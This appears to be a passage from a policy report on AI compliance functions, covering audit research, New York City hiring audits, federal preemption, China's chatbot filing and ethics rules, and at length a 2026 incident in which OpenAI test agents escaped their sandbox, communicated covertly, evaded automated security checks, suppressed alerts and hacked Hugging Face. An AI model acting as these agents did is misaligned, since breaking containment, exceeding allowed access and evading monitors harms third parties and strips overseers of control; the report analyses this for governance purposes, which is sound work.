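Researchers had examined many of these choices before Illinois acted. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), by Aidan Homewood and colleagues, describes a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option for each of six choices: who conducts the review, what evidence they use, how they assess compliance, what the company discloses, how the findings affect its decisions, and when the review happens. According to the paper, reviews are likely to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but also to bring costs, security risks and possible reputational damage. Illinois has settled the timing and most of the disclosure, but has left the method of assessment and the effect on releases largely open.

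*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "assurance levels" that would help readers judge how much confidence an audit can support. A clean report based on two weeks with selected documents would carry a lower level than one based on long access to staff and systems. Illinois auditors must describe their methods and the information they reviewed, so they could adopt such a scale without a change in the law.

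### The hiring audits in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires any employer using an automated hiring tool to have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year and to have posted a summary of the results. The auditor mainly calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool shortlists 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool, though the employer may still face a discrimination lawsuit.

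For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. Some of the other employers may still have complied, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no posted audit uses no such tool, thinks its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

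*Auditing Work* (2024), by Lara Groves and colleagues, draws on interviews with people who worked in the new audit market. It found that the law did not clearly define which tools it covered or what made an auditor independent, so auditors, software suppliers and employers interpreted these terms themselves, in ways that failed to protect applicants.

The city did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, operators misdirected 75% of them. Complaints were always likely to prompt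 little enforcement, because rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them.

Illinois will probably avoid the worst of these problems. It has a handful of large developers to watch, while the city has thousands of employers. Because Illinois defines these developers by computing power and revenue, they have less room to decide privately that the law does not apply to them. From 2027 each developer must also file a disclosure statement, and the agency will publish a list of those that have filed, which anyone can compare with the published audits. The penalty for skipping an audit is up to $1 million for a first violation, compared with a maximum of $500 in the city.

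Audit quality may be a bigger problem in Illinois, however. The city's auditors had a simple formula to apply, whereas Illinois auditors must judge whether a company substantially followed a document it wrote itself. The Comptroller repeated the city's reviews, but the Illinois act does not require the state to repeat any of an auditor's work. The city's experience is therefore a better guide to what happens when nobody enforces an audit duty than to how good the Illinois audits will be.

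### The attempts to override state law

No federal statute or court ruling has overridden the three frontier laws. The Senate rejected a broad override by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported that the task force began in January 2026 but that other parts of the plan had stalled, including the Commerce Department's review of state laws. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, the order helped to narrow or roll back laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas but did not stop those in California, New York and Illinois.

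In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to act, taking the view that states should not be allowed to regulate AI development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). On 1 July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can implicitly override conflicting state laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no power to do this.

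The most serious proposals come from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes their June draft, which would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. In return, large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Companies could have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The audit requirement would have been considerably stronger than Illinois's, but would have expired along with the freeze on state laws unless Congress renewed it.

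In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (Los Angeles Times, *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, 2026). It would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of the three state laws. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would instead let more protective state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections, but it is not yet clear what they will do about AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The administration has largely preferred voluntary safeguards, including a White House accord with developers (Tam, *United States*).

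Other states may not wait for federal legislation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Utah Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, who plans to reintroduce his own bill and objects to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the same panel that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses. His point is fair for AI law in general but weak against these three laws, because their framework and audit duties apply only to large developers.

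Trahan's approach would still require someone to decide which law is more protective. That would be hard if, for example, a federal law required more frequent audits than Illinois but required less of the results to be published. Illinois's act partly addresses this by letting a developer comply through a federal law that the state agency has designated, provided that law requires incident reports and independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. New York allows the same only for incident reports.

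## OpenAI in 2026: what internal review did before and after the Hugging Face attack

The first Illinois audits are more than a year away, so the best evidence of how an AI developer's compliance function performs under strain is a failure at OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI already had most parts of a typical compliance function, including a written safety framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, security monitoring and a board committee that could stop a release. It has since published enough to show what several of them did on particular days, but much less about who made the decisions or what the board committee knew.

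### A committee that can stop a release

A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to satisfy the attorneys general of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object, in exchange for commitments about OpenAI's governance.

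The most important commitments in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) concern the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation, not the company, and oversees safety and security in model development and deployment. A contract must give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. The committee can require safeguards and halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. When deciding on safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

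On paper, this committee is stronger than Meta's privacy committee, which cannot stop a product. But there are few rules on its membership. The agreement names only the chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He must sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. OpenAI also had a year to find at least one more director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. It had not done so by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by lawyers from two advocacy groups. The two directors OpenAI added in July served on both boards.

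The campaign also found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, although its members are part-time directors. The company must give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, but the contract is not public. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization".

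California can take a dispute over the agreement to court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's powers, and its senior staff must be available to meet his office every quarter. But the agreement sets no penalties and does not require the committee to use its powers, so a committee that never stopped anything would still comply.

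The states based these powers on OpenAI's existing practice. The agreement refers to a resolution that OpenAI's board had passed in September 2024, and says the approval right should be "consistent with current practice". As with SB 53, officials made a company's voluntary practice harder to abandon.

Some evidence suggests the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in the same trial, over Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more information had delayed other releases, and that it had met no pushback. US prosecutors ask whether compliance staff have ever stopped a transaction. OpenAI could answer yes, though it has not said which models the committee delayed or why.

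### From a first message to an attack

The attack began during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable experimental model it never intended to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some of them got stuck, left messages for one another on a shared internal service, and eventually looked for the answers on Hugging Face.

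This is the sequence in OpenAI's technical report of 26 August:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents during training | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the shared service | After an alert, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
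| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Opened a security incident, took the service offline and began to rebuild it |
| 7 July | | Resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | |
| 16–17 July | | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, after Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in |
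| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems | Received an alert, stopped the tests and linked its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | | Disclosed its involvement |

About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 took part in the attack, according to Not For Private Gain. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents could read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

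The agents gained nothing from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them already had an answer that the company's grading software would accept. They had read online about a stricter version of the test and wrongly believed that this answer was not enough. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join in.

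### Approving and monitoring the tests

OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its products have, to measure the most its models could do. This is a sensible way to measure a dangerous capability, but it makes the test environment the main protection for everyone outside it. OpenAI says it had tested and validated that environment, and that the agents escaped by combining flaws nobody had known about.

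OpenAI's reports do not identify who approved the tests or who approved restarting them on 7 July. They describe the Safety Advisory Group's general role of judging models' capabilities and the adequacy of safeguards, but do not record whether the group reviewed either decision. A review before release could not have helped, because OpenAI was not planning to release the model that did most of the damage. This is a clear example of the problem with internal deployment, since the model caused harm while the company was still finding out what it could do.

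Someone approving the tests could also have asked whether the tasks could be solved. ExploitGym's creators say that some may be impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A reviewer who knew that about a fifth of the tasks might be unsolvable would have had good reason to ask what a very persistent model would do when it got stuck.

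OpenAI's ordinary security tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. But OpenAI did not monitor these tests with its software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, although it had used that software on many training runs and on most of the coding agents its staff use. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the company has since improved its monitors with the attack in mind.

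The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. They found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid humans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. If anyone had been assigned to read the logs, they might therefore have noticed the agents' plans fairly easily.

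### Who was told

Escalation failed more clearly than monitoring did, because the people in charge of the response did not have the information they needed, although others at the company did. Someone at OpenAI saw part of the problem in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The responders on 27 June had worked out that the agents were using the shared service as a message board. Yet OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July were unaware of the board and did not grasp how much the agents were communicating. The staff who rebuilt the service erased the messages as a side effect, and OpenAI restarted the tests two days later.

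OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the attack and that some early signals should have led to a faster response. It has not explained why the on-call staff thought the run could continue, whom they consulted, or what the team that noticed the messages in May did about them.

Under the new rules, responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, someone needed a reason to stop the run. OpenAI is also specifying which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests that some of this was unclear before.

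Almost nothing is public about what the board committee did in these weeks. In its first statement on the attack, OpenAI (2026) said that the committee was overseeing the company's review and receiving regular briefings on the new controls. Not For Private Gain points out that nobody outside knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes. The committee's powers probably extend to tests, because it oversees development and can require safeguards, although the agreement with California mentions only halting releases as an example. But its directors are part-time and have no known staff, so they can stop a test only if an employee tells them something is wrong with it.

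OpenAI did better at public reporting. It disclosed its involvement the day after discovering it and published a 37-page technical report five weeks later. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to notify even the state, because the attack fell outside the law's narrow definition of an incident.

The independent report is longer, at 91 pages, but narrower. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July. The public can use their report to check OpenAI's account of how the agents behaved during the attack, but must rely on OpenAI, whose staff made the mistakes, for an account of the warnings in May and June and the decision of 27 June. An internal auditor who reported to the board could also have examined the staff's decisions, but OpenAI's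 reports do not mention one.

### A pause in training

In the days after the attack, OpenAI shut down the experimental models and paused an important stage of training on the models it planned to release. On 26 August it said its largest training run would stay on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. It restarted that run two days later, according to Not For Private Gain. The pause had already delayed the company's work and cost it money, but two days left little time to gather new evidence.

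The attack was only one of OpenAI's reasons for the pause. The company had also made a preliminary finding that GPT-6 Astra, its next model, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and its Preparedness Framework did not yet specify safeguards for that level. Not For Private Gain takes the pause as a sign that the framework still has some force, but criticises OpenAI for working out Astra's safeguards only when it needed them.

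The pause shows that OpenAI will sometimes slow commercially important work for safety. But it came just after a very public failure, which gave the company an unusually strong reason for caution. Kolter's two formal delays came before the attack and are better evidence of how OpenAI behaves under ordinary pressure, although the public knows much less about them.

### Three dismissals

On 8 October, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers OpenAI had fired the week before, published a letter about their dismissal to the company's board, Safety and Security Committee and Safety Advisory Group, among others. They feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute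 over AI risks*.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that managers told him, without details or anything in writing, that they were firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

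OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation found a serious breach of trust beyond what their letter described. In the company's statement, reproduced in the Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. It declined to discuss individual cases further. OpenAI had earlier told the Wall Street Journal that the researchers had mishandled information "outside established company procedures", a statement Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

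Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A developer must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, particularly when those secrets could help someone steal a model, and it may have evidence it cannot publish. But an outside investigation depends on staff speaking frankly, and OpenAI has not said publicly exactly what Korbak did wrong. His former colleagues may therefore decide it is safest to tell METR as little as possible, even if the dismissals were justified.

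Korbak might have a claim under SB 53 if he could show that his internal warnings contributed to his dismissal. But if OpenAI dismissed him over what he told METR, as he says his managers claimed, the law probably offers him little protection, because it does not cover reports to outside evaluators.

### California goes to court

State officials began pressing OpenAI for more information in August. CyberScoop reported that 15 attorneys general had written to the company and that Alabama's had subpoenaed it. California opened a formal investigation the same month and served its own subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The federal response was a voluntary accord between the White House and the developers.

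On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, which was supposed to oversee the company. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

The state brings the first of its two claims under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, failed to follow its own internal policies, and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. The allegation about internal policies resembles the Midas Project's accusations under SB 53, but it is not limited to the framework that OpenAI published for that law.

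The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld such a claim against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Nuisance law is mainly about ending a continuing problem, so OpenAI will probably argue that it has already fixed the environment the agents escaped from.

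The state alleges that OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control over its agents in tests. The figure is OpenAI's own count, and the incidents were not necessarily all cyberattacks. In late July the company had mentioned only "a small number of cases" in which its models used exposed credentials on other services, a narrower category. The complaint also alleges attacks on code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases containing health information. If the state can show that escapes were common and continued after July, OpenAI will find it much harder to present the attack on Hugging Face as a rare accident.

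The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A year earlier, OpenAI had promised the same office timely information about its operations. If the allegation is true, officials got little practical access from that promise when they most needed it.

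The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53. Neither claim depends on a breach of SB 53, so the state avoids that law's weaknesses, including its reliance on frameworks that companies can word vaguely. The state could still use a breach of SB 53 to show that a practice was unlawful, because the Unfair Competition Law allows claims based on violations of other laws.

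The state is seeking court orders that would change how OpenAI operates, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and the profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court treated 80 escapes as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalty would be only $400,000. The total could be far larger for misleading statements, because California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person who received a misleading statement. The court orders would probably matter more than the penalties, as they did for Meta.

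### How a promise becomes evidence

Under the Unfair Competition Law, a statement can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured people it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state can compare that assurance with OpenAI's admission that it did not run its reasoning monitors on the tests in question.

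Internal policies can be useful evidence even if the public never saw them. If staff ignored an internal rule requiring them to stop a test after an agent reached the internet, the rule would show that OpenAI had recognised the danger and considered stopping practical. The company would then struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable or the precaution unreasonable. The state's argument seems strongest for the period after 27 June, when OpenAI's responders knew that agents in a hacking test had compromised a service and were communicating through it. It is weaker for early May, when an agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the same service, because OpenAI's reports do not mention staff noticing a problem until later that month.

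In Edelman's employment cases, judges often treated an employer's policy as a sign that it had obeyed the law. Bonta instead treats OpenAI's policies as a standard that the company failed to meet. OpenAI's own practice could therefore influence what a court considers reasonable, but to the company's disadvantage.

However, this approach penalises candour. Much of the public evidence against OpenAI, including the dates of the missed warnings, comes from the company itself. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that the complaint also cites the company's October disclosure that internal agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Other developers may respond by writing vaguer policies and publishing shorter reports. California's rules of evidence generally prevent a plaintiff from using later repairs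 to prove fault, but they do not necessarily protect a company's account of what went wrong. A legal duty to publish such accounts would reduce the problem, because a company could no longer protect itself by staying silent.

### OpenAI's reply and the other laboratories

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort since the attack to understand and address misaligned behaviour, citing its detailed technical report, the independent report, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. He added that OpenAI took misalignment seriously and would keep working constructively with the attorney general on industry-wide safety standards. CBS News' *California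 AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* carries much of the same statement. When California served its subpoena, Pusateri had said that OpenAI had notified the affected organisations and was continuing a broader review of its models' activity.

Other developers have had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained access to three organisations' systems during security tests, and Meta later reported that at least one of its models had hacked real systems before release. Not For Private Gain says that both companies had accidentally left models without a closed test environment, but considers OpenAI's case the most serious in scope, sophistication and impact. Google DeepMind, Mistral and xAI had disclosed nothing comparable by late July, though KQED cautioned that they could still have had incidents.

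The comparison gives OpenAI some support. If several leading developers cannot reliably contain their models, the cause is partly technical, and suing one of them will not fix it. It may also be unfair to sue the company that has published the most about its failure. But the state's main allegations concern warnings that OpenAI's staff missed and promises it allegedly broke. Model escapes at other companies do not refute those allegations, and OpenAI's public reply does not address the charge that it withheld information from investigators.

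Florida had sued OpenAI earlier, on 1 June, and its case also involves the company's assurances. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites OpenAI's web page on parental controls. At least eight states are suing over alleged harm from ChatGPT, including harm to children, the Associated Press reports. In October OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. Florida's suit names Sam Altman as a defendant alongside five OpenAI entities, whereas California's names no individual. The Florida court may therefore have to decide whether a chief executive is personally responsible for the company's safety promises. Meta's 2020 order addressed that question in advance by requiring Mark Zuckerberg's signature.

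## China: ordered self-assessment and ethics committees

China's government gets involved much earlier than California's, whose officials began asking how OpenAI supervised its tests only after its models had attacked another company. The Chinese government orders companies to set up safety functions, a national standard describes the tests they should run, and the internet regulator tests public chatbots again before launch. Most of this effort goes into controlling the content of chatbots' answers, above all on political topics.

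### From recommendation feeds to chatbots

The first of these duties came in 2022, in rules for recommendation algorithms such as those that choose videos for a user's feed. Article 7 requires providers to have management systems for areas including algorithm review, ethics review, security assessment, incidents and personal data (Stanford's DigiChina translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022). They must also have specialist staff suited to the scale of the service. This is management-based regulation because the law names the required systems but leaves their design to the company.

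Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, including a report assessing their own algorithm. They must file within ten working days after the service starts, and the regulator must accept the filing within 30 working days if the documents are complete. On paper, this is registration after launch, not a licence. The fine for breaches such as missing management systems is only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000).

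In August 2023, interim measures for generative AI extended the assessment and the filing to public chatbots and image generators. They do not cover research or systems that companies keep from the public. The wording of the filing duty barely changed, but Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous account based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024, reports that in enforcing it the regulator added a second, much harder filing for generative AI. One lawyer said that practice had started first and formal law might follow. The regulator's own procedures filled in the details of a vague legal duty, a role that companies' procedures played in American employment law.

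### The tests in the national standard

The current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and range from subverting state power to obscenity and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and the rest cover commercial violations, the rights of individuals, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would struggle to pass the filing process.

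Suppose a start-up wants to release a chatbot that handles only Chinese text. Its assessment would include these checks:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample, no size set | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
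| The same data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions judged by people and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

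The start-up also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it must update every week. It updates the question banks every month.

The last test in the table prevents a chatbot from passing the previous test simply by refusing every political question. The bank of questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The start-up's chatbot may refuse no more than 15 of 300 such questions.

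The standard is much less exact about staff. The number who monitor the service must be "appropriate" to its scale, but the standard sets no minimum. An assessor should interview them to check that they understand their duties, which include following national policy and analysing complaints. Staff who label training data must pass an assessment, and nobody may review their own labels. The company must also name a person in charge of intellectual property in the training data, but it need not appoint a senior officer for overall safety.

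The pass rates are weak because they average over all the risks. The smallest permitted bank could contain 50 questions about terrorism among its 2,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A chatbot that gave dangerous answers to all 25 could still score 97.5% and pass comfortably. The standard would be stronger with a separate pass rate for each serious risk.

About 40 organisations drafted the standard, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Companies therefore helped to write their own tests, as they did in Europe. In an April 2024 article, Alibaba asked for fewer controls on training data and more reliance on checking outputs, but the final version kept the 5% limit on bad content in each source.

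### What the regulator tests again

The company runs these tests itself or hires an outside agency. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* (Bit Wise) reported that almost no companies had hired one. The company then submits its self-assessment report, service agreement, data-labelling rules, keyword list and test questions. Up to this point the procedure resembles European self-certification, except that the company has to submit its documents.

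The company then opens test accounts so that the provincial office of the CAC can question the chatbot. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the regulator used outside agencies for this work. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds. The CAC has not published its tests, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content to be the priority. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* reported that many questions concerned politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping.

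Provincial officials often want better results than the standard requires. NetEase, a technology company, has advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%. NetEase sells compliance services, so it has some incentive to make the process sound demanding, but its advice is consistent with the lawyers' accounts of repeated testing.

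Scholars have disagreed about whether this process amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who had observed that many firms only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that officials had turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. For public chatbots, the interviews support Sheehan's view. An app that just calls a model already on the register needs only a local registration.

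The second check is also uneven, because test accounts let officials see a chatbot's answers but not the data that trained it. Several lawyers said the requirements to trace training data were hard to enforce, and a technology worker in Beijing argued that companies could hide data that broke the rules. The pass rates for training data therefore depend much more on the company's honesty than the pass rates for answers do.

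### What the filing figures show

By 31 October 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China had accepted filings for 1,245 generative AI services, and local offices had registered 955 apps or features built on filed models, according to the regulator's notice for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The number of filed services was 190 in August 2024. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that these figures are not counts of models or companies.

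In those two months the CAC accepted 133 new services, or about two a day. That is a heavy load if each service goes through several rounds of testing, even with provincial offices sharing the work. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the regulator was already struggling to keep up and was considering full review only for riskier models.

The government publishes acceptances but not failures, so outsiders can't calculate a pass rate. A company that falls short usually keeps trying, and one that gives up doesn't appear in the published record. The strongest public sign that officials can hold back a product is from 2023, when Chinese companies delayed chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Such a delay costs a company with a product ready to sell far more than a fine of 100,000 yuan.

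The register also makes it easier to spot public services that have avoided filing or registration, because a public service must display the name of the model it uses and a filing or registration number. A public chatbot without a number is more obviously suspicious than a New York City employer without a posted bias audit.

### Ethics committees

Ethics review is supposed to begin before the research does, whereas the filing deals with a service that is nearly ready. Rules from 2023 require every organisation that does ethically sensitive research to have a review committee. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* lists two kinds of AI among the subjects that need review: models that can sway public opinion, and systems that make decisions largely on their own and could put lives at risk.

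Ten government departments adopted more detailed rules for AI on 20 March 2026 and issued them on 3 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* provides an unofficial translation.

If the start-up wants to train a more autonomous model, the project's leader first applies to the committee. The application describes the algorithm, data, planned tests and expected users, and includes a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five members, drawn from fields such as AI, ethics and law, must attend the meeting. They consider, for example, whether the system might discriminate, whether users can intervene in its operation, and whether its logs would let someone trace a failure.

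The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or reject it. It must generally review an approved project again within 12 months, and it can suspend or end the work if the risks change. A company without a suitable committee can use an outside service centre.

A Chinese committee can in principle stop a model that the company intends to use only internally, which the filing rules would miss. Meta's privacy committee cannot stop a product, and most European and American laws focus on release. But the measures require the company to ensure the committee's independence without specifying how, so a researcher who votes against a flagship model may still depend on its sponsors for promotion. The measures also don't protect committee members against dismissal, as Meta's compliance officers are protected.

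For three kinds of project, a government-organised group of experts must re-examine the committee's decision:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

Public chatbots could easily fall into the second group. However, Article 26 allows a project to skip the expert review if it already needs a filing or similar approval that takes ethics into account. A chatbot company could therefore avoid a fairly broad review because it faces a narrower one at the CAC.

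There is much less evidence about how the committees behave than about the filing. Companies must register their committees on a national platform and submit annual reports, but the measures do not require them to publish the committees' decisions. The AI rules are also only eight months old. Outsiders do not know how many projects committees have rejected or whether managers accepted those decisions, so they cannot tell an active committee from one that exists only to satisfy the rules.

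### Biology and loss of control

An earlier version of the standard, a technical document from February 2024, briefly addressed severe risks. It called for developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological or chemical weapons, but it included no tests for these abilities. The passage does not appear in the May 2024 draft or in the final standard's list of 31 risks. A tester could include a question about making a pathogen under terrorism or national security, but the standard does not require one.

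A single question would also reveal little about whether a model can guide a novice through many steps of laboratory work, including after the user has tried to get round its safeguards, which is what an evaluator needs to know. Bit Wise noted that the draft did not require such adversarial attempts in its question tests, and the final standard still measures single questions and answers, though it requires companies to monitor for malicious inputs once the service is running. Loss of control is even harder to detect with single questions, because OpenAI's agents did their damage through actions rather than through anything they told a user.

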